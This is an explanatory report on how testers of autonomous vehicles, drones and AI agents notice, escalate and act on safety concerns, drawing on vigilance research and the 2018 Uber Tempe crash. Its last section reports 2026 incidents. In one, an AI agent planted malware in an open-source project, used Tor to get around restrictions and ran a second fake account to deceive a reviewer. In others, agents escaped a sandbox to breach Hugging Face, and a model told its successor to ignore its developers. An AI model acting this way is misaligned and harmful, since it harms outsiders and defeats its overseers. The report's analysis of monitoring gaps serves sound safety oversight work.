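# How people testing autonomous systems notice, report and act on safety concerns

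## What people are there to do when an autonomous system is tested

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, crewless ships and AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers test these systems before release, often in places where a fault could hurt people who have no part in the test. They add human supervision during the test, and its safety depends partly on whether the people around it notice a problem, report it, and get the test stopped or changed.

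Laboratory work cannot remove the need for this. In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, questioned industry practitioners, and concluded that no test programme can cover every situation an autonomous system may meet. A system that learns may also respond differently to the same input at different times. Some faults will therefore appear for the first time during a trial.

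The crew of a test vehicle has to assume that the developer has not yet found the serious faults, while a passenger in a commercial robotaxi can reasonably assume that it has. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), voluntary guidance from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, says companies should pick test drivers who like new technology without trusting it naively, and who expect it to fail. Some crews cause failures on purpose. Scott Brenton, chief of safety at NUAIR, a drone test site in New York, described two series of 45 flights in which crews forced the aircraft to malfunction to find out whether a parachute would save it.

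A person is part of the safety design of a trial, just as the brakes are. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a specification from the British standards body, therefore covers the override controls, because a takeover by the driver counts as a safety measure only if the controls reliably allow it. Regulators also classify tests by whether a safety driver is present. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that California requires manufacturers to test first with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. The British government's guidance *Interacting with self-driving vehicles* separates trials, which have a safety driver, from pilots, which have none and fall under another scheme.

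LaCelle and Hill (2021), in *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*, argued that a human backstop is not enough, because people need time to understand a situation before they can take over, and because untrained drivers make poor safety operators. The second reason applies mainly to ordinary motorists, but professionals also need time to understand a situation.

### Who watches, and what they can halt

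A safety operator is the person whose job is to watch an autonomous system during a trial and intervene if it behaves unsafely. An intervention is an immediate action that overrides or halts the system, such as braking. On a public road, the safety operator usually sits in the driver's seat, and companies call this person a safety driver, test driver or vehicle operator. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for such tests, spelled out the job when it rewrote its rules in 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the test driver must watch the traffic around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the driving system handles the situation, and must be able to take over immediately.

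The person watching the vehicle can also do so remotely. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes between a remote driver, who can steer and brake the vehicle, and a remote assistant, who can advise it or prompt it to make a safe stop but cannot drive it. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) explains that British law does not require the operator to be on board, so long as that person is prepared to take back control and has the means to do so. Away from public roads, the minimum for vehicles that go no faster than 15 mph is an emergency stop control. In June 2026, the department's page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) announced a revision to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements.

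There is less industry guidance for operators who are farther from the vehicle. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) leaves out remote driving, and BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* covers remote operators only if they can see the vehicle directly. Wherever the operator is, an intervention stops only one vehicle, while the rest of the fleet keeps driving with the same software.

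Drone tests take place on a range, where the people on the ground divide the work. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Test centres*, one officer directly oversees the commands sent to the aircraft and the data it sends back. A range safety officer can end the flight if it endangers people or property. Curtiss-Wright's *Implementation of a Flight Termination System*, a supplier's account, lists the equipment: a command console, an encoder and a transmitter, then a redundant receiver and a device that terminates the flight. Terminating a flight may mean losing the aircraft, so the officer has a reason to hesitate that a driver with a brake pedal does not have.

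The operator of a crewless vessel may sit in a control centre on shore. In *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) summarised the views of 30 specialists, who warned that an operator on shore may miss what a crew would sense on board.

When an AI agent is tested, there may be no one watching. Staff measure what the agent can do by starting evaluation runs, each of which is one attempt at a set task, and they may start a great many. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of 122 runs in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute had no monitoring built to follow the runs as they happened. Its security staff noticed an agent's unsanctioned activity from unusual network traffic, the evaluation team began reviewing that activity within minutes,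 and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Staff could halt the whole test at once and cut off internal access to the most capable models, which is far more than a safety driver can do.

### Who answers to whom

Titles and reporting lines differ between organisations, and a road trial has the fullest set of roles. For early tests, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a crew of two with clearly divided duties. The safety operator attends only to safety, while a second operator helps monitor the system and the surroundings. Either operator must be free to raise a possible problem. The crew answers to a supervisor, who briefs it at least daily on software changes, known limitations and the route. The supervisor reports to the test lead, who is in charge of the trial and can start, change, pause or end it. On-call staff, such as engineers or security specialists, do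 not watch the test but must respond when someone contacts them.

A safety department works best outside this chain of command. A test lead has a schedule to keep, and safety staff who worked for the test lead would have to persuade their own boss to break it. Brenton reports directly to NUAIR's chief executive and says this helps keep risk control effective. NASA's safety case for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight names three different people as chief pilot, aviation safety officer and range flight safety lead. On a military range, the chain of command ends with the range commander, and a review document from the Naval Postgraduate School is meant to inform the commander of every known risk, from a crash to an aircraft leaving its assigned area.

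The Department for Transport holds the safety operator responsible at all times for the safe operation of the vehicle, and the organisers for the safe conduct of the trial. An operator can meet the first duty by braking, but needs other people to change the route, fix the software or halt all test drives, which the second duty may require.

### From noticing to recording

A concern is a person's judgement that the system, or the way people are testing it, may cause harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a tester might be concerned that a vehicle in a city trial brakes late when it comes up behind cyclists, although it has never hit one. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop or change the test. Seven steps lead from the first sign of trouble to a safer test: notice, judge, speak, reach someone with authority, decide, act and record.

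The safety operator has to notice unusual behavior, such as the vehicle braking harder than normal as it closes on a cyclist. An operator who is glancing at a screen will miss it. A very cautious operator also misses it, because they brake early every time and never learn what the vehicle would have done.

Then the operator has to judge what the event means. The vehicle did stop, so the operator may attribute the event to a wet road, or remember a similar problem from the list of known limitations at the morning briefing and assume that the engineers are already dealing with it. If five operators each see the event once, none of them will know that it is recurring.

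An operator who thinks something is a fault then has to report it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants companies to train all test staff to document their concerns, and to encourage staff to share them openly. A contractor in the second week of the job may still understate the problem to avoid looking nervous, saying only that the car was "a bit late on the brakes today".

The message must also reach someone with the authority to stop the drives. The second operator's agreement can feel like an answer, but neither operator can ground the fleet. A braking engineer who reads a note in the team chat may be able to fix the software but has no say over tomorrow's drives. Staff may also not know whom to call. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, included escalation in the training of remote drivers but left it out of the minimum list for test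 drivers in the seat.

If the concern reaches the test lead, the lead has to decide whether to carry on, keep the vehicles off streets with cycle lanes, or stop. The lead may misjudge the risk or make no decision. Saying "let's keep an eye on it" leaves the vehicles on the same streets with nobody assigned to watch for the problem. In its 2023 text, the Department for Transport encourages organisers to agree plans for pausing or ending a trial during an investigation or after an incident, but late braking that has hurt nobody may not prompt an investigation or count as an incident.

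Somebody then has to act on the decision. On Wednesday afternoon the lead bars the vehicles from those streets, but the evening crew has already had its briefing and takes the old route.

The last step is to record the concern, the decision and the reasons. The department recommends that a recorder in the vehicle log every intervention and its time, and the consortium asks crews to document unplanned interventions and add new limitations to the briefing list for later shifts. A time stamp alone doesn't show why the operator braked, and the regulator may not have a copy of the record. The California DMV used to require a report whenever a test vehicle left autonomous mode. It dropped that rule in 2026 because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks only about takeovers that respond to a system failure. A record of precautionary braking near a cyclist would probably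 exist only in the company's own files, if at all. Without that record, a new crew that meets the same fault six months later would have to start from the beginning.

Each step depends on the one before it, so modest losses at each step add up. If each of the first six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 concerns in 100 would end in action (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These numbers are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent. For example, an operator whose last report got no reply may not report the next concern.

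### Channels and barriers

A concern travels through a channel from the person who raises it to the person who decides what to do about it. A formal channel has a written record and a named recipient who must decide and reply. An informal channel is any other route, such as a conversation, a chat message or an email that nobody has to answer. A written record alone does not make a channel formal. Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance, crews log issues after each trip and a separate team reviews unfamiliar events, so there is a record and a recipient of sorts, but nobody has to answer the driver. In the cyclist case, a defect form that a named safety officer must decide on and answer by the next morning would be formal. The chat message would be informal even if the test lead read it within a minute.

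A safety barrier is a measure that people rely on to prevent an accident or limit its harm, and whose performance they can state and check. Brakes qualify because engineers can measure stopping distance. A safety operator can qualify if the organisation tests the override and measures the operator's attentiveness and reaction time. For a reporting route, the equivalent measures would be the share of concerns that reach someone with authority, how long that takes, and the share that get a decision. An informal route leaves few records for calculating these figures.

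The evidence on how people perform these steps is uneven. Accident investigators have reconstructed a few failures in great detail, especially the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. Their reports leave out the trials in which someone's concern was heeded and no accident happened. A few researchers have interviewed the people who monitor these systems. Most experiments on attention and on speaking up come from aviation and medicine, where ranks, training and teams differ from those of a test crew. For AI agents, the main sources are accounts of incidents published in 2026 by the companies and public institutes involved, which chose what to include.

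## Keeping a safety operator attentive

A safety operator spends most of a shift watching a system work correctly. When a fault occurs, the operator may have only seconds to respond. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and have found that people do it badly, even when they are trained and motivated.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* defines vigilance as keeping one's attention on something for a long time while rarely having to respond. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators began missing submarines on their screens. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer took a double step, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of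 the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the miss rate stayed near that level for the remaining hour.

Researchers have since found the same decline with many other displays and tasks, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts. People also respond more slowly the longer they watch, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Slower responses matter to a driver who has two or three seconds to brake.

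*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) acknowledges that psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during long periods of watching, after more than 75 years of research. Some think monotony lowers a person's general arousal, while others think watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. The answer would affect how companies plan shifts, because operators need something to do if they are bored but rest if they are exhausted.

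Automation complacency is a person's tendency to check an automated system less after seeing it work well for a long time. It can affect someone who is wide awake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simple flight simulator, where volunteers had to keep a target centred by hand, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges. An automated routine dealt with engine faults but missed some, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught only about a third of these misses when the routine's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the misses.

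*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this experiment and many later ones. It concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that examines transport accidents, reviewed research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Tempe crash. It noted that people catch fewer failures in a system that seldom fails. A laboratory routine that misses at least one fault in eight is much less reliable than a car that drives for weeks without doing anything dangerous, so the laboratory results probably overstate the share of failures that a safety operator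 would catch.

In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers shifted their attention towards other tasks, such as using a tablet, when the car drove itself. Drivers may also feel less responsible for what the car does, even though they are still legally accountable, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026).

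### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Its only occupant was a 44-year-old safety operator in the driver's seat.

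The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she had 152 hours of experience with the car in that mode. One person's experience proves little about a system's safety, even though so much uneventful driving can feel like proof. Someone who completes 73 laps without a dangerous failure still cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of one in 25 laps (0.96⁷³ ≈ 0.05).

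Before the car left the garage, the operator took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of view of the camera that filmed her. Her account streamed a television show for the whole 39 minutes that the car was on public roads. Investigators found that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

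The investigators reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and the video:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
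| 1.5 | Label changes to "other"; software plans a path around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still on hold | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

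Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely saw people doing so.

The engineers added the one-second hold because they worried about false alarms. If a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, the software waited for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the hardest braking allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. No alarm sounded at the start of the hold. Uber was therefore relying on the operator in the emergencies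 that its software could not handle, and in Tempe she got her first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

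The NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's test-vehicle crash in Arizona was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. Investigators ruled out fatigue and any lack of training or experience as factors.

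They also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but that is only a partial explanation. She set up the phone before the car left the garage, so her attention did not drift during a long watch as it did for Mackworth's volunteers. She was breaking a rule covered in her training. The research on complacency helps explain why breaking it may not have felt dangerous, and it gives companies reason to expect other operators to do the same.

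Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her case gives other operators a strong reason to keep their phones out of reach, but it may also discourage them from admitting a lapse.

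### How long an attentive operator had

When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 350 feet away and nothing blocked the operator's view. A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet per second. If it brakes at 0.7 g, or about 22.5 feet per second squared, it needs 66² ÷ (2 × 22.5) ≈ 97 feet to stop. That left 253 feet, or 3.8 seconds, for an operator whose eyes were on the console to look up, see the pedestrian and start braking.

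The real margin was probably smaller. The car was coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. Investigators thought that even an attentive operator might not have seen the pedestrian until the road straightened, about 243 feet before impact. The same calculation from that distance leaves 2.2 seconds.

The investigators' own estimate was two to four seconds. They assumed harder braking, at the 0.92 g that police had calculated for that road, but got slightly shorter times of 1.9 and 3.5 seconds. They appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time the car would have taken at constant speed. This is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only half as much ground as one that keeps its speed for the same time.

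The operator looked up about one second before impact. The car was some 60 feet from the pedestrian and could not have stopped even if she had braked hard immediately. If she had braked a little earlier, slowing down might have been enough, because the pedestrian was still walking. In the 17 successful simulations, the car's braking gave the pedestrian time to get out of the way.

Uber's expectations of its operators could leave them even less time to react. According to the investigators, the company expected an operator to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled an object. An operator who follows that rule has to spend part of the two to four seconds confirming that a collision is imminent.

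### Who watched the operators

When this operator started her training in 2017, Uber had two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat ready to take over, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. A lone operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone.

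The Tempe site had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about one supervisor for every 16 operators. Each car had a camera that filmed the driver. Uber said that managers checked the videos at random, but also that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

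It is hard to tell from this figure how common phone use was. Uber recorded a check only if it revealed a violation, so the 18 cases could have come from 20 videos or from 2,000. Without knowing how many checks it had made, the company could not say how well they worked as a safety barrier.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at a video of this operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had a clean disciplinary record. She had earned a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began to work alone. The NTSB lists the bonus criteria as professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

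Uber also weakened its video checks when it moved to one operator per vehicle. Managers relied on reports to decide whose video to watch, and the colleague in the next seat was the person most likely to report an operator's phone use. Once operators drove alone, an operator could use a phone every night without anyone seeing it. Uber also encouraged operators to report their own violations, but its disciplinary policy made dismissal the penalty for using a phone while driving, so few operators were likely to report themselves for it.

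Regular checks would not have taken much time. A supervisor with 16 operators could have watched ten minutes of video from each of them every week in under three hours. This operator looked down so often on the night of the crash that almost any ten minutes of video from that drive would have shown her doing it.

Uber's self-driving division had no operational safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, ran the tests and also managed safety. Days before the crash, a manager emailed senior colleagues a warning about the test programme.

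### What might keep an operator watching

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put a second operator back in every car, installed cameras that monitored the driver's gaze, and limited time in the driver's seat, among other changes. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the cameras began to address the weaknesses in oversight. The investigators based this on the design of the measures and did not compare how attentive operators were before and after.

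A second person in the car may see a hazard that the driver has missed, and also discourages the driver from watching television. But a second person reduces the time when nobody is watching the road only if the two people's lapses don't fully coincide. If each looks away 34 per cent of the time, as the Tempe operator did, and their lapses are independent, both look away at once for 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 12 per cent of the time. If the same empty road bores them both, so that the passenger looks away during two-thirds of the time that the driver is looking away, nobody is watching for 0.34 × 0.67 ≈ 23 per cent of the time. The second person has then removed only a third of the unwatched time.

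Two crew members' lapses are likely to coincide to some extent. People on the same night shift get tired together, and both have seen the car handle the same route without trouble. Each may relax because the other is there. The passenger also has to look at a screen to take notes. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid's advice or assume that all is well when it gives no alert, affects teams as well as individuals. A crew can reduce the overlap by agreeing, for example, that the passenger looks at the tablet only after the driver confirms that they are watching the road. In a case like Tempe, though, a colleague's presence might have helped more than having a second person watch the road, because few people would stream a show for 39 minutes in front of a workmate.

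**Gaze cameras.** Uber's new cameras set off a chime when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds, and the system sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The chime alone might not have saved the pedestrian, because the operator's last look down began only six seconds before the impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake to a stop, and a chime after five would have sounded just as she looked up. The report could have helped more. She had looked at the console for 26.5 seconds more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a supervisor on duty to read the report would have had time to call her and end the drive.

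Cameras track where the eyes point, but a person can look straight at the road while thinking about something else. People also get used to warnings. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* mentions two Tesla crashes, in 2016 and 2018, in which the drivers did not stay attentive despite receiving warnings. Those cars checked only for hands on the steering wheel, a cruder measure than gaze. Still, unlike the other measures, cameras give an organisation a continuous record of how much of each drive the operator spent looking at the road. A test lead can set a minimum and act when an operator falls below it.

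Before the crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after four and a half hours, and recommended one every two and a half hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Shorter stints probably reduce fatigue, but two hours is still four times the half-hour it took Mackworth's volunteers to get noticeably worse at watching a blank dial. His result may not apply to driving, because a road offers more to look at. Neither of Uber's limits is based on a published measurement of how long a safety operator stays attentive.

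The new limits would have made no difference in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and investigators found no sign of fatigue. Companies that put two people in a car can have them swap seats more often, but the passenger doesn't get a real rest because they are also supposed to be watching.

Uber required operators to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, partly to keep them vigilant. Supervisors could have checked this on video but rarely did. Research supports giving a bored operator something to do, but experiments on complacency show that people miss more when other tasks compete for their attention. The best tasks are therefore probably those that keep the operator's eyes on the road. When Uber had two people in a car, the passenger called out road signs, which requires looking outside. The tablet that replaced the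 passenger drew the operator's eyes inside the car.

Researchers have tried using conversation to reduce the fatigue of having nothing to do. In the test-track study *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), volunteers sat in an automated car as it drove monotonous laps at up to 50 km/h. A software agent either started a short spoken conversation with them or stayed silent. The researchers told the volunteers not to chat with the safety driver, because that might also have affected their fatigue. Talking may keep a safety operator awake, but one who is deep in conversation can still miss a pedestrian.

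Another option is to give the operator part of the driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared drivers who stepped in only when necessary with drivers who continuously corrected the automation through the steering wheel. Continuous correction is part of driving, so it does not compete with watching the road. But it suits an ordinary car better than a test vehicle, because an operator who corrects every small error hides the faults the test is meant to reveal.

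In the 1993 experiment, volunteers watched more closely when the automation's reliability kept changing, so regularly staging failures on a closed course might be a cheaper way to keep operators alert on the road. Nobody could safely stage such failures in traffic, and the effect might fade after a few weeks of uneventful driving.

### When the monitor leaves the driver's seat

Since 2025, some companies have moved the person who watches the car out of the driver's seat, or out of the car. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in the summer of 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor. Landymore reports in *There's Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi* that these monitors sometimes had to intervene to prevent an accident and occasionally took full control. A person in the passenger seat can watch the road as well as a driver can,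 but has no pedals or steering wheel in front of them. Any extra time they need to intervene comes out of the few seconds they have to prevent an accident.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides in Austin, Texas, with no safety monitor in the car. A video by a Tesla enthusiast showed other Teslas driving behind the robotaxi, and the trade publication Electrek reported that the monitors were now watching from those cars. BGR noted in *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* that nobody had officially confirmed what the trailing cars were for.

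If the following cars did carry monitors, those monitors had a worse view than they would have had inside the robotaxi. The robotaxi hides part of the road ahead from them, including a pedestrian who steps out close to its front bumper. A monitor in another car also has to send any command over a radio link. During a half-second delay, a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet, and the delay takes up about a quarter of the 2.2 seconds that an attentive operator would have had after the curve in Tempe. The driver of the following car is less likely to get bored, but has to divide their attention between two vehicles.

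Other companies test with nobody in the driver's seat. On 24 November 2026, Uber and the robotics company Nuro announced that they had begun such tests on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area. Uber had by then sold its own self-driving division. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will take the first rides and that the companies expect to open the service to the public in early 2027.

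People can only help an empty car remotely, and how attentive they must be depends on the kind of help they give. A remote assistant, who cannot drive the car, can wait for an alert, which is much easier than watching for a rare fault. But the car has to detect a problem before it can send an alert. The software in Tempe did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been far too late for a remote assistant to read an alert, understand the scene and respond.

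A remote driver who watches the whole trip could catch a fault that the software has missed, but has to stay vigilant in front of a screen, much as Mackworth's radar operators did. The driver has less to hold their attention because they cannot feel the car brake or swerve and are in no personal danger. Giving one driver several cars to watch, which is tempting because most of the time none of them needs help, would divide the driver's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition.

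## Noticing trouble in tests that run too fast or too long to watch

A safety operator watches one car for one shift, but people who test AI agents may start a hundred evaluation runs in an afternoon and leave them going overnight. Willison (2026), drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's technical report, describes a 34.5-hour timeline for the worst run in the institute's July 2026 incident. Watching that run from start to finish would have taken five people working eight-hour shifts, and it was one of 122 runs.

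Agents also write faster than anyone can read. In another incident that month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged in roughly five days. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 24 eight-hour days to read them all.

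People running such a test therefore work mostly from records. A transcript contains an agent's commands, their results and often its written reasoning. A log lists events such as network connections. Software can search both and send an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual, and another AI model can summarize a long transcript. People see all of this seconds to weeks after the agent has acted. Their main difficulty is choosing which of thousands of records to open.

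### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute measures how well AI models can attack computer networks, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. In late July 2026, its staff ran seven models on a new range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. They gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

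Between 25 and 28 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who could approve it. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and found no evidence that they caused harm. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

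On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began its review within minutes and soon found the harmful code. Staff ended every run within the hour and suspended access to four models across the institute (SC Media, 2026).

Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came at least two days after the first unsanctioned action. Halving the detection time would have ended the runs at least a day earlier, compared with half an hour at most from halving the response time. An organisation that publishes only the time from alert to shutdown leaves out the longer delay.

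No one was monitoring the runs themselves, so detection also depended on the security software reacting to the agent's Tor connection, which the agent used to get around a website's restrictions. An agent that sent the same deceptive messages over an ordinary connection would not have set off the same alert. The institute's staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledged that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

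Staff might have noticed one problem without new software. In some runs, they had mistakenly given agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, so the agents worked on the false premise that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents also broke rules with the correct instructions. A tester who read one transcript closely on the first day, before starting the rest of the batch, would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake.

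### The outsider who noticed first-hand

A student in Texas recognised the harmful code while the test was still running. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, 24. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for open-source projects to contribute to. He warned on one project's message board that a proposed change contained hidden malware.

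The account that had proposed the change denied Demir's accusation. A second account, run by the same agent in the name of an engineer in Germany, then said that the code was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in his own isolated environment, asked an AI chatbot to help him evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The project's owner rejected the change for security reasons.

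Two people who disagree with you are hard to ignore, especially when both give detailed technical explanations. Demir dealt with this by testing the code, which gave him evidence independent of what either account had told him. Staff who review an agent's transcript need a similar check, because the agent also wrote much of what they are reading.

His warning protected the software project but did not alert the institute. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, so he had no reason to contact a British government laboratory. The agent's accounts were in invented names, so the project's owner could not have traced them to a test either. If testers let agents contact the outside world at all, they could require accounts that name the organisation and give an address for complaints. A stranger who noticed something wrong could then reach people able to stop the run. This would help only if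 the agent kept to the approved accounts, and the agent in July might not have.

Testers can't count on outsiders to notice trouble either. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases, and had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

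### Reviewing afterwards, alerting live and blocking

Monitoring after the fact means searching the records of runs that have already finished, or that have gone on for some time without anyone looking. It cannot prevent the first harm, but reviewers can see the whole run and look for things that nobody thought of beforehand. After its incident, AISI searched old evaluations for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

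Safety incidents can take weeks to discover. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) gives dates for two incidents at OpenAI. One happened on 15 May and came to light ten days later. In the other, on 18 July, a model wrote instructions in its own working notes telling its successor to ignore the developer's messages. Staff discovered this 22 days later, on 9 August.

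A later search also depends on what records people kept. The SC Media column argues that evaluators should be able to tell, months afterwards, which runs used a faulty set-up. In one test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, staff thought the test environment was sealed off from the internet, but it was not. Staff who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to watch for outside connections. Once they learn otherwise, they need a record of each run's version and settings, or they have to treat every run as suspect.

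Live monitoring that flags behaviour alerts a person during the run and leaves them to decide what to do. OpenAI expanded its system of this kind after the Hugging Face incident, which began in evaluations where its monitors for misbehaving models were not switched on (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026). In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's staff could therefore investigate while the training run was still under way.

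OpenAI also replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left people plenty of time to act. But the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because the engineers had improved the system with this case in mind. The September alert is better evidence, though it is only one case.

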